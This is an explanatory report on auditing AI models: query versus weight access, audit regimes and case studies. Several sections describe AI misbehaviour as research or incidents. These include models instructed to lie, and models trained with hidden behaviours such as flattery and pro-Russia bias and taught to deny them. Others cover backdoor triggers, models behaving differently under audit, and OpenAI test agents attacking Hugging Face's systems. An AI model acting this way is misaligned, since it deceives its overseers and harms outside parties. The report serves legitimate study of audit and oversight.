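*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* accepts that some audits may need more than queries, but it lists advantages of using queries alone. The same test works on boosted trees and on a language model, and queries carry less risk than stronger forms of access. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. The disagreement is largely about how much deeper access adds for a particular question, which researchers can measure.

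### Trading access against queries and computing

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. For each, they varied the auditor's access to the model, number of queries and computing power, which they measured as the number of parameters in the probe.

A neural network computes its answer in layers, and the numbers each hidden layer produces are called its activations. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. The next level added the model's score or token probabilities. Each further level added the activations of one more hidden layer, working back from the output towards the input. The researchers tried each combination of access, queries and computing 64 times.

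In the first audit, the probe had to estimate a fairness gap:

fairness gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data with five inputs, rewarding or penalising the gap during training to produce gaps of many sizes. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries.

The second audit tested whether the probe could tell honest responses from falsified ones, using 1,500 small classifiers that also had five inputs. To falsify a response, the developer reported the classifier's response to a different case from the one the auditor asked about. The researchers chose a substitute case on which the classifier made the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

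The third audit used four open-weight language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt, and classified the reply as a lie or not. A reply counted as a lie only if the model otherwise answered correctly on that statement.

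| Audit | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error of the estimate) | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, except with small probes | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Falsified responses (AUC) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per classifier | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUC) | The first visible hidden layer adds 0.13, and each later one 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 replies adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 when the auditor has 3,000 replies |

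Access mattered little for the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The lender could therefore measure it on a hosted model from the outputs alone. If the model flags 12% of 1,000 invented applications from one group and 8% of 1,000 from another, the gap is 4 percentage points, give or take about 2.6 points. With 10,000 applications from each group, the margin shrinks to about 0.8 points.

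When responses were falsified, a probe given only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries it had, because either answer is plausible for almost any case. Activations help because they carry traces of the input that the classifier actually processed. The layer nearest the input added much information that later layers had lost.

### When one resource can replace another

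Goyal and colleagues draw level curves, each joining the combinations of access, queries and computing that give the same audit quality. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many, the auditor can use either combination.

In lie detection, more data nearly made up for the lack of access to hidden layers. The average AUC was 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer, and 0.90 with 3,000 replies and no hidden layers. For the Mistral model, more data could make up for the missing layer completely. No amount of data could replace access for detecting falsified responses, at least if the auditor saw only the final decision. A lender that can't get a vendor's activations could therefore ask for a larger query allowance and still do a good fairness audit, but it could not use the extra queries to find out whether the vendor was reporting the model's real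 answers.

These exchange rates come from a favourable setting. The classifiers in the first two audits had five inputs and three small hidden layers, far simpler than a commercial credit score. The researchers trained the probes on more than a thousand similar classifiers whose true fairness gaps or falsified responses they already knew. A real auditor usually has one model and no such collection. The level curves also show the best of the 64 attempts at each combination, so a typical attempt would do worse. However, a better method than these probes might learn more from the same resources.

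The language models were of realistic size, but the probes did not work well on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the AUC averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training set and only 0.67 on others. For one kind, in which a model deliberately chose a wrong answer, results were close to chance for two of the models, and extra access tended to make the results worse. The probes may partly have learned to recognise the effect of an instruction to lie. An auditor who gets deeper access and trains a lie detector on staged lies could therefore trust it too much.

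### An audit of 32 stroke models

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested how well a frontier model can audit other models through queries alone. The audited models turn a row of numbers into a risk, as the lender's own trees and a bought credit score do. Liu and Yang trained eight of them, including logistic regressions, boosted trees and neural networks, on records from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients. Each predicts death or disability from 25 inputs, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The researchers then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models.

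Each flawed copy had one of three kinds of flaw. Some understated the risk for a group of patients, enough to turn a true prediction of 50% into 27%. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that being unconscious, for example, would appear to improve a patient's chances. The rest had a sudden jump in predicted risk at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which ones had flaws. It could write code that sent invented patient records to the model and returned the predictions, but it could not see the weights or any files. It was prompted to look for the three kinds of problem but was not told that anyone had planted them. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

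GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed models. All three misses were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of the reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result amounts to 23 of 24 independent cases (95% interval: 80% to 99%). A script the researchers wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew the kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. For a lender that knows what it is looking for, such a script is still cheaper and easier to check than a frontier model.

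GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 (60%) failed the check that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers had expected no more than 10% to fail. Most of the failed reports described effects that were in the model. In 412 of them the effect was smaller than the check required, and in 79 it held only for some patients. The program could not find the effect described in the remaining 164, which were 15% of all checkable reports. Runs on clean models produced more reports than runs on flawed ones, with an average of 17 compared with 10.

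These lists would be tedious for a person to sort through, but the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. Liu and Yang suggest that a program should check each report with further queries before anyone reads it. This check needs no patient outcomes, but it doesn't show whether the model is right about patients. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra listed in the clean models, only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs.

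In each audit, GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula that imitated the model, and access to the weights made little difference to the formula's accuracy. For the two clean neural networks, the formulas explained 95.1% of the variation in the model's predictions when GPT-6 Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it had only queries. This comparison includes only six runs with weights, and it did not test whether weights would help the auditor find flaws.

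### A language model that decides from a table

Some language models also decide from a short list of facts. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten named fields. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. An AI auditor saw ten cases with a model's answers and had to predict the model's other decisions.

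The researchers trained some models to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none. When explanations were truthful, an auditor who read them predicted 82% of decisions correctly, compared with 73% from the answers alone. No method that looked inside the model did better. When explanations were false, reading them lowered accuracy from 75% to 73%, while the best method that looked inside, which traces how much each field affects the answer, reached 79%. Several other internal methods gave no reliable benefit in any of the three conditions.

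Seeing inside the model helped most when queries were scarce. With three cases instead of ten, the best method that used inside access was about ten points ahead of the answers alone when explanations were false or missing, and its lead shrank as the number of cases grew. The lender can send thousands of invented applications, so it would probably gain little from the weights when a decision depends on ten fields.

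### Why free text is different

The stroke models had 25 inputs, which makes 300 possible pairs. A script can vary each input while holding the others fixed, then try all the pairs. Each group whose risk was understated made up at least 6% of the patients in the training data, so 100 patients drawn at random would almost certainly include someone from any given group.

A covering letter has no fixed list of inputs. Six words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁴ sequences. A model might handle almost all letters well but still pass every application that contains one particular phrase, and varying one input at a time would not lead the auditor to that phrase.

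Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how many random queries an auditor needs to encounter such a trigger. The arithmetic is the same as for a test without failures. If a phrase appears in one letter in a million, the auditor needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of encountering it. Srivastava adds that the share of letters containing the phrase can differ between the tests and actual use. For example, the phrase may be absent from all the lender's old letters, and a dishonest broker may then put it into every letter it submits. The auditor would then learn almost nothing about future losses from even a perfect record on the old letters.

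Srivastava also proves that an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier replies does no better in the worst case than one who fixes them all in advance, because the replies to ordinary letters reveal nothing about the trigger. Most real faults are easier to find than this worst case. A model that misreads one unusual payslip will probably misread similar ones, so an auditor can use one error to find others. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses only queries to find prompts on which a model consumes excessive resources and to estimate how likely such prompts are. It worked on 12 models, including two frontier models, but the estimates varied substantially with the assumed mix of prompts. An auditor who reports that a failure has a probability of one in 100,000 therefore has to state what mix of prompts that figure assumes.

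### Does looking inside find hidden behaviour?

The evidence so far is mixed on whether access to the weights helps auditors find rare behaviours in free text, although it should be most useful there because queries can miss them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit these behaviours. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

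With ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It had a second language model write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text rather than as a chat. Tools that read or altered the model's activations did worse than the best tools that only queried the model. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models easier to audit, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confession. In the group of models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

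Some tools produced useful clues among a lot of noise, and part of the problem was that the investigator followed the wrong clues or failed to turn a good one into the right guess. A more capable investigator might do better. The degree of black-box access also varies, and a hosted service that accepts only formatted chats would not let an auditor use the best tool.

Models with planted behaviours are imperfect stand-ins for real ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training a model to have a planted behaviour can damage its general abilities. They retrained 80 of the models from *Pando* with a gentler method. One inside tool, which reads a model's intermediate predictions from its middle layers, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Damage to the test models may therefore explain some of the poor results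 for inside tools.

Casper and colleagues' point that queries can't rule out rare failures still stands, but this evidence weakens the assumption that an auditor with the weights can currently do so. The clearest advantage of holding the weights may be being able to train the model further. OpenAI's tests of modified copies of gpt-oss, for example, would have been impossible through queries alone. Goyal and colleagues' experiments tested access only up to activations, so they did not measure the value of training the model further or of having documents and training data.

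### Defences against a prepared audit

A developer, or the model itself, can behave differently under audit than in ordinary use. An auditor can guard against this by sending queries unannounced through an ordinary customer account. A lender is well placed to do this because it already sends hundreds of real applications a day and can mix invented ones among them. The invented applications have to look real and arrive at a normal rate, since 10,000 versions of the same payslip in one afternoon would be easy to notice. The auditor doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but sees only the model's outputs.

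Deeper access makes falsification harder. A dishonest developer can easily change a "no" to a "yes", but if the auditor can also see activations, the developer has to supply ones that fit both the answer and the input. The experiment on falsified responses used genuine activations from the wrong input, and did not test a developer who computes forged activations to match.

Developers resist deeper access partly because they fear leaks, and Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce that risk. The developer could let auditors run any analysis they like through an interface while the weights stay on its servers. Or auditors could write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer would run them on the real ones. Both arrangements depend on the developer's machines returning true results, so a suspicious auditor would also want attestation. Auditors could instead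 work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who do on-site work at nuclear facilities.

### Interactive proofs

An auditor can also have the developer do most of the work and then check it in a way that exposes cheating. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, work out how much effort this saves the auditor. Their proofs concern an average, such as an error rate or the share of applications that a model flags, whereas the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier show that a model computed one answer correctly.

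Suppose a vendor claims that 5% of its model's explanations contain an error, and that a loan officer needs 20 minutes to judge each one. An auditor who works alone must judge about 5,000 explanations to estimate the rate to within 0.6 percentage points. With the vendor's help, the simplest version of the method goes as follows:

1. The auditor draws 20,000 applications at random and sends them to the vendor. A sample of this size estimates the error rate to within about 0.3 points.
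2. The vendor runs the model, judges all 20,000 explanations and sends back every verdict.
3. The auditor checks that the verdicts add up to the claimed rate, then picks 1,000 of them at random and judges those explanations itself.
4. If any verdict is wrong, the auditor rejects the claim.

To understate the error rate by 0.3 points, the vendor would have to falsify 60 of its 20,000 verdicts. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 misses all 60 is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. The auditor therefore gets the same precision of 0.6 points with a fifth of the work. The vendor's help saves even more work at higher precision, since halving the margin would take an auditor alone four times as many judgements, or 20,000, but only twice as many, or 2,000, with that help.

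In general, let *g* be the gap between the largest error the auditor must accept in a claim and the smallest it must reject. The number of judgements the auditor makes then grows in proportion to 1/g instead of 1/g², while the vendor's work grows in proportion to 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that no such method can do fundamentally better. They also describe a version in which the vendor sends only the total number of errors. The auditor asks for the totals for each half of the sample, picks one half at random and repeats the step on that half until a single explanation remains, which it judges itself. The vendor must state both totals before it knows which half the auditor will pick, so a false total is likely to lead to a contradiction if the auditor repeats the whole process enough times.

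The loan officers on the two sides also have to agree on what counts as an error. The method tolerates some disagreement only if *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. The two loan officers in the earlier grading example disagreed on 15% of explanations, so *g* would have to exceed 30 percentage points, which would make the audit useless. The lender and the vendor would first have to write a clearer rubric.

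The method reduces the number of judgements the auditor needs, but not the amount of data. If the applications come from real people, the auditor still has to collect all 20,000 and share them with the vendor, and Couteau and colleagues prove that no interaction can reduce that number in proportion. They suggest generating synthetic applications instead. The parties first fix the model, the generator and the rules for judging. A public lottery draw then determines which applications the generator produces, so the vendor can't prepare for them in advance. The vendor judges the whole set once, and any number of auditors can then check its work, each with the same saving in judgements. But the result holds only for the synthetic applications, which may represent small groups of borrowers badly.

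Couteau and colleagues describe their work as a framework, not a finished auditing system. It assumes that the vendor doesn't change the model after learning what is in the audit set, so the auditor would also need a hash or a cryptographic commitment that identifies the model. The certificate stops applying when the vendor updates the model. It also covers only an average, so it could miss rare cases. A phrase that appears in one letter in a million, for example, would probably not appear in any of the 20,000 applications.

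## What do independent audits look like in practice?

An auditor's access to a system depends on who ordered the audit, whether a law requires it and whether anyone can download the model, so auditors rarely get to choose their access. The table compares four examinations of very different systems.

| System | Who started the examination | What the examiners had | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
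| Hiring tools in New York City | Employers and software vendors, because a city law requires audits | Counts of candidates by group and result | Whether a tool selects some groups less often than others |
| Rotterdam's model for finding welfare fraud | Journalists | The model and its training data | How the model scored people and which details raised a score |
| GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight language model | The US government | The downloaded weights | What the model can do and which requests it refuses, but little about its training |
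| OpenAI's agents in a security incident of July 2026 | OpenAI and two research organisations, by agreement | Records that OpenAI supplied, talks with staff and six days on site | Answers to seven agreed questions |

### The impact ratio in New York City

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the first law that makes companies audit commercial hiring software for bias and publish the results. An employer may use certain automated tools to screen people for a job or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

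The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio:

selection rate = candidates selected from a group / all candidates in that group

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men, the selection rates are 30% and 40%. The women's impact ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, and the men's is 1 because they have the highest rate. The auditor calculates the same ratios for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

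As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 does not set a minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, keep using the tool and still comply with this law, although other discrimination laws continue to apply.

Chance can also make a ratio look better or worse than it should. If the tool had selected 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio would again be 0.75. But the gap between the two rates would be 10 percentage points, give or take about 13, so the tool might not favour men. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 4 points.

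Many tools give each candidate a score instead of a yes or a no. The auditor then replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 5 women and 15 men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

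The law does not cover loans, but the lender could calculate the same ratio for its flags. If it flags 12% of one group and 8% of another, 88% and 92% avoid a flag, and the ratio of those two rates is a reassuring 0.96. But the lender flags the first group at 1.5 times the rate of the second. Both calculations are correct, so the lender and its auditor should agree in advance whether to count the people flagged or the people not flagged.

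The impact ratio, like the fairness gap described earlier, requires only a tool's outputs, so an auditor can calculate it for any of the lender's three designs. But it doesn't show why a tool selects fewer women, or whether the people it selects are good at the job.

The candidates in the audit may also differ from the employer's own. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, says that a vendor can commission an audit of its own tool, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring that an audit is done. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' candidates. The Epic sepsis model illustrates the risk, since its accuracy varied a good deal between hospitals.

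### How many employers complied

Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can therefore conclude that it needs no audit.

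*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, looked at what employers did in the law's first year. For the study, 155 students checked 391 employers as a job applicant would and found 18 published audits and 13 notices about the use of a tool. This does not show that the other employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell whether an employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance".

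Nearly all of the 18 published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results may have chosen not to publish them, and the published audits alone can't show which explanation is correct.

The city has more power than a student searching the web, but it did not do much better. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the department had found one. The 17 violations are unproven,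 but the gap is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that the department did little to look for violations proactively and reviewed bias audits poorly. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The law also counts auditors as independent only if they didn't help to develop, distribute or use the tool, don't work for the employer or the vendor, and have no financial stake in either. But the company under audit can still choose and pay the auditor. It may prefer one whose earlier clients got good results, which gives an auditor who wants more work a reason to be lenient.

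### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Journalists who examined a Dutch welfare system were not working for a client and had much better access. From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score welfare recipients for fraud risk, and investigated some of those with high scores. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, eventually obtained both the model and its training data through freedom-of-information requests. It published the results with *WIRED* in March 2023.

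The model was classical, much like the lender's boosted trees. It had 315 inputs and was trained on the records of 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. With a copy of the model, the journalists could invent a person, change one detail at a time and see how each change affected the score. In these tests, being a woman, having children or speaking little Dutch could raise a person's score. The city could not have interfered with the scores, because the journalists ran the model themselves.

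The training data also let them check whether the model had learned from a fair sample. A model trained on past investigations can learn the habits of the officials who chose whom to investigate, as well as the signs of actual fraud. An audit like New York's would have shown whether women got high scores more often than men, but not which inputs caused any difference or whether it began in the records.

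The examination came only after Rotterdam had suspended the model in 2021. It also depended on freedom-of-information law, which applies to public bodies. A journalist could not use that law to obtain the lender's decision trees, because the lender is a private company, and would probably have to submit applications and compare the results.

### Testing a downloaded model without its developer

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an examiner can test it without the developer's permission or knowledge. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, its test of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled.

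CAISI first had to show that it was running the model properly. It used a version with lower numerical precision, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers, and followed Z.ai's recommended settings. It then repeated two of Z.ai's published tests, one in science and one in mathematics, and got matching results, so a poor score on other tests was unlikely to be due to a fault in CAISI's setup. Small changes to the setup could still affect scores, which were 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

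CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from about six months earlier. Z.ai had placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on programming tasks. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

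GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 12 percentage points on a public set of programming problems and by 19 on CAISI's private set, which suggests why private questions are useful. The gap could be wider on the private set because GLM-5.2 was trained on the public problems, but it could also be wider because the tasks differ. In the private test, a model must rewrite whole programs in another language.

In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about computer attacks, but it never refused to continue on ten tasks that involved building working attacks step by step. CAISI tested only the safeguards that come with the weights and did not remove them, whereas OpenAI had removed those of gpt-oss. CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

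### What the weights do not reveal

CAISI did not test Z.ai's own hosted service or other companies' copies of GLM-5.2, and it warns that their results may differ, especially for safeguards. A lender that rents the model from one of these hosts therefore can't assume that CAISI's findings apply to that service.

CAISI also could not learn from the downloaded files which data Z.ai had used, what the company's own tests had found or who could have tampered with the training. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the centre under its new name, lists searching for backdoors in foreign models among the centre's tasks, but the published assessment of GLM-5.2 reports no such search. Even if the centre had searched and found nothing, the model could still contain a hidden trigger, for the reasons given in the discussion of rare phrases.

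CAISI is independent of Z.ai but has interests of its own. Its duties, listed on the same page, include helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" in international standards, and the page describes some foreign systems as those of adversaries. Readers can guard against bias more easily here than with a closed model, because a laboratory in any country can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public tests, though it would need CAISI's questions to repeat the private ones.

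Auditors could not fully test another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, before they could download it. Moonshot released it as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, with the weights due later that month. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) could run only selected tests because of how the model was hosted, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They estimated its overall skill at computer attacks from a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once it could download the weights.

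CAISI needed developers' help to test the American hosted models in the GLM-5.2 report, because it measured their abilities using versions with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get. CAISI arranges this access through voluntary agreements, so a developer could decline. Z.ai could not have stopped the government from testing GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

### Four levels of assurance for hosted developers

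If nobody can download a model, an auditor has to get access from the company that holds it. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits of such companies. Its central idea, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), is that AI companies should not judge their own work.

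*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that the best outside assessments still lack features that are standard in other industries, above all wide use of non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | What the audit involves | Is it feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of a particular system, which relies heavily on information from the company | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
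| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, and coverage of all the relevant systems, processes and risks | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can rule out significant deception by the company | No |

A higher assurance level means that readers have better reason to believe an audit's findings, not that the company is safer. An AAL-2 audit could find serious faults, while an AAL-1 audit could find none but leave readers to trust the company's account on many points.

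Suppose a developer states that only 20 employees can copy the weights of its newest model. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the access policy and report that it sets this limit. An auditor with deeper access could inspect the server permissions and interview the administrators. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would also have to rule out that the company had falsified its records or kept a second copy of the weights elsewhere. Nobody can do this yet, but Brundage and colleagues outline research that might make it possible.

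The proposed audits would examine the whole company as well as the model, because a model can cause harm before its release, for example if staff use it internally without adequate controls or if someone steals it. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and user data, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. They would not measure the miss rate on the lender's loans, so the lender would still have to test that itself.

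Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors should therefore state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding should lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about a safety filter could lapse when the developer replaces the filter. If the developer discloses such changes, a lender could then check whether a published conclusion still covers the version it uses.

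### Cost, confidentiality and independence

Audits are expensive, and the cost rises with the level of assurance. Brundage and colleagues accept this, and expect automation to reduce some costs but not remove them. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 only for the companies closest to the state of the art. That limits the total expense but doesn't help a smaller developer that finds even an AAL-1 audit too expensive, and there are still few qualified auditors.

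A second objection is that auditors could leak trade secrets or information that would help an attacker. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. An AI company could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive documents on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a later pilot in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the weights or showing Google the questions. The questions came from an unused part of a safety test by the industry group MLCommons. Both sides first approved the software, then used attestation to confirm that the same software was running in a protected part of Google's hardware. The weights and the encrypted questions were then loaded there, and only AVERI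 could decrypt and grade the answers.

The pilot is good evidence that confidentiality need not prevent an outside test of a closed model. But it used a small model that was more than a year old. The method protected a set of questions and answers, so it would not help an auditor who wants to read training records or ask staff why they overruled a warning.

Independence is harder to secure, because the developer usually pays the auditor, controls the auditor's access, or both. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

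Several people who wrote the proposal also have an interest in it, because they work for organisations that already assess AI models or insure against their failures, and would probably get more work if audits became common. This is a reason to want evidence from actual audits, though it does not make the proposal wrong. Few audits have been done at the higher levels. Developers in most places can still refuse to be audited, though a few laws have begun to require audits of the largest developers.

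### The developers' own account

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, groups its members' use of outside assessors by purpose. An assessor may confirm the developer's own tests, use different methods to check its conclusions, or supply skills and staff that the developer lacks.

An assessor can check a developer's work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design or examining how the developer reasoned from the results to the decision to release a model. These checks find different faults. Rerunning a test may reveal that a scoring program marked correct answers as wrong. Reviewing the design may reveal that a test meant to measure the ability to build a biological weapon measures only general knowledge of microbes. Examining the reasoning may reveal that the developer claimed more than the tests can support.

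In 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, did a review of the last kind when it examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR (2025) found the evidence reasonably complete and judged that Anthropic's published reasons, on balance, justified its redactions. A reviewer in this position can detect a weak argument but would struggle to detect false evidence, because the developer supplies the records.

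Outside experts can usefully help a developer with its own testing, but this is not an audit in the usual sense. A biologist who designs a test for a developer has contributed to the work that an auditor should examine.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and the developer may be unable to share confidential methods. The Forum adds that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that results are hard to compare because the field lacks technical standards. Brundage and colleagues would agree with most of this, but they differ mainly on who should make decisions about assessments. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors "where appropriate" and at the depth they consider useful. Brundage and colleagues object that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments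 that use non-public information.

### Internal audit

A developer can also set up an internal audit department, as banks and listed companies commonly do. Its staff work for the company but report to the board of directors instead of the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) argue in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that such a department could see more, and more continuously, than most outside assessors. It could also examine risks that model tests do not cover.

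One proposal divides an audit into three levels. At the model level, auditors would check whether the tests for dangerous abilities are sound. At the system level, they would examine the controls around the model, such as logs, permissions and the protection of the weights. At the governance level, they would look at who can approve a release and whether anyone can override a safety objection.

Findings about the model become outdated fastest because new versions and new attacks keep appearing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases come about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of the model would miss two or three of them. Rules about who approves a release change less often, and auditors can examine them at lower cost and without delaying a launch. But good rules don't help if the underlying tests are wrong, so the board needs evidence from all three levels.

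A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees pose less risk of a leak but depend on the company for their careers. An outside firm is more independent but may have less access to information. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination, with a chief auditor inside the company who brings in specialists and gives them only the information each task requires. They base this on auditing practice in other industries and do not report a trial at an AI developer.

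The lender can use the same arrangement for its flagging system, whichever design it chooses. Its internal auditors can examine the log, the permissions and the work of the human reviewers. For a hosted model, the lender would also have to rely on the developer's internal audit or on an outside one. The developer's internal auditors normally report to the developer's board, so the lender may never see their findings.

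### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then allowed three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

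The parties reached an agreement on July 29. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They had agreed on seven questions, about matters such as which models took part, what instructions the models had and how they reasoned. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13.

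All other questions were out of scope. The researchers did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended or whether the company's investigation and planned remedies were adequate. They also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI wrote a separate report, which the researchers did not see before publication and did not check.

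| Subject | What OpenAI provided | What it withheld or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the agents' work | About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full written reasoning | Direct access to the systems that held the data, though the researchers could request more |
| The models | A hosted model to help analyse the records | Use of the main model in the incident, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either |
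| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | None reported |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the general scope and terms | The right to redact any other non-public information |

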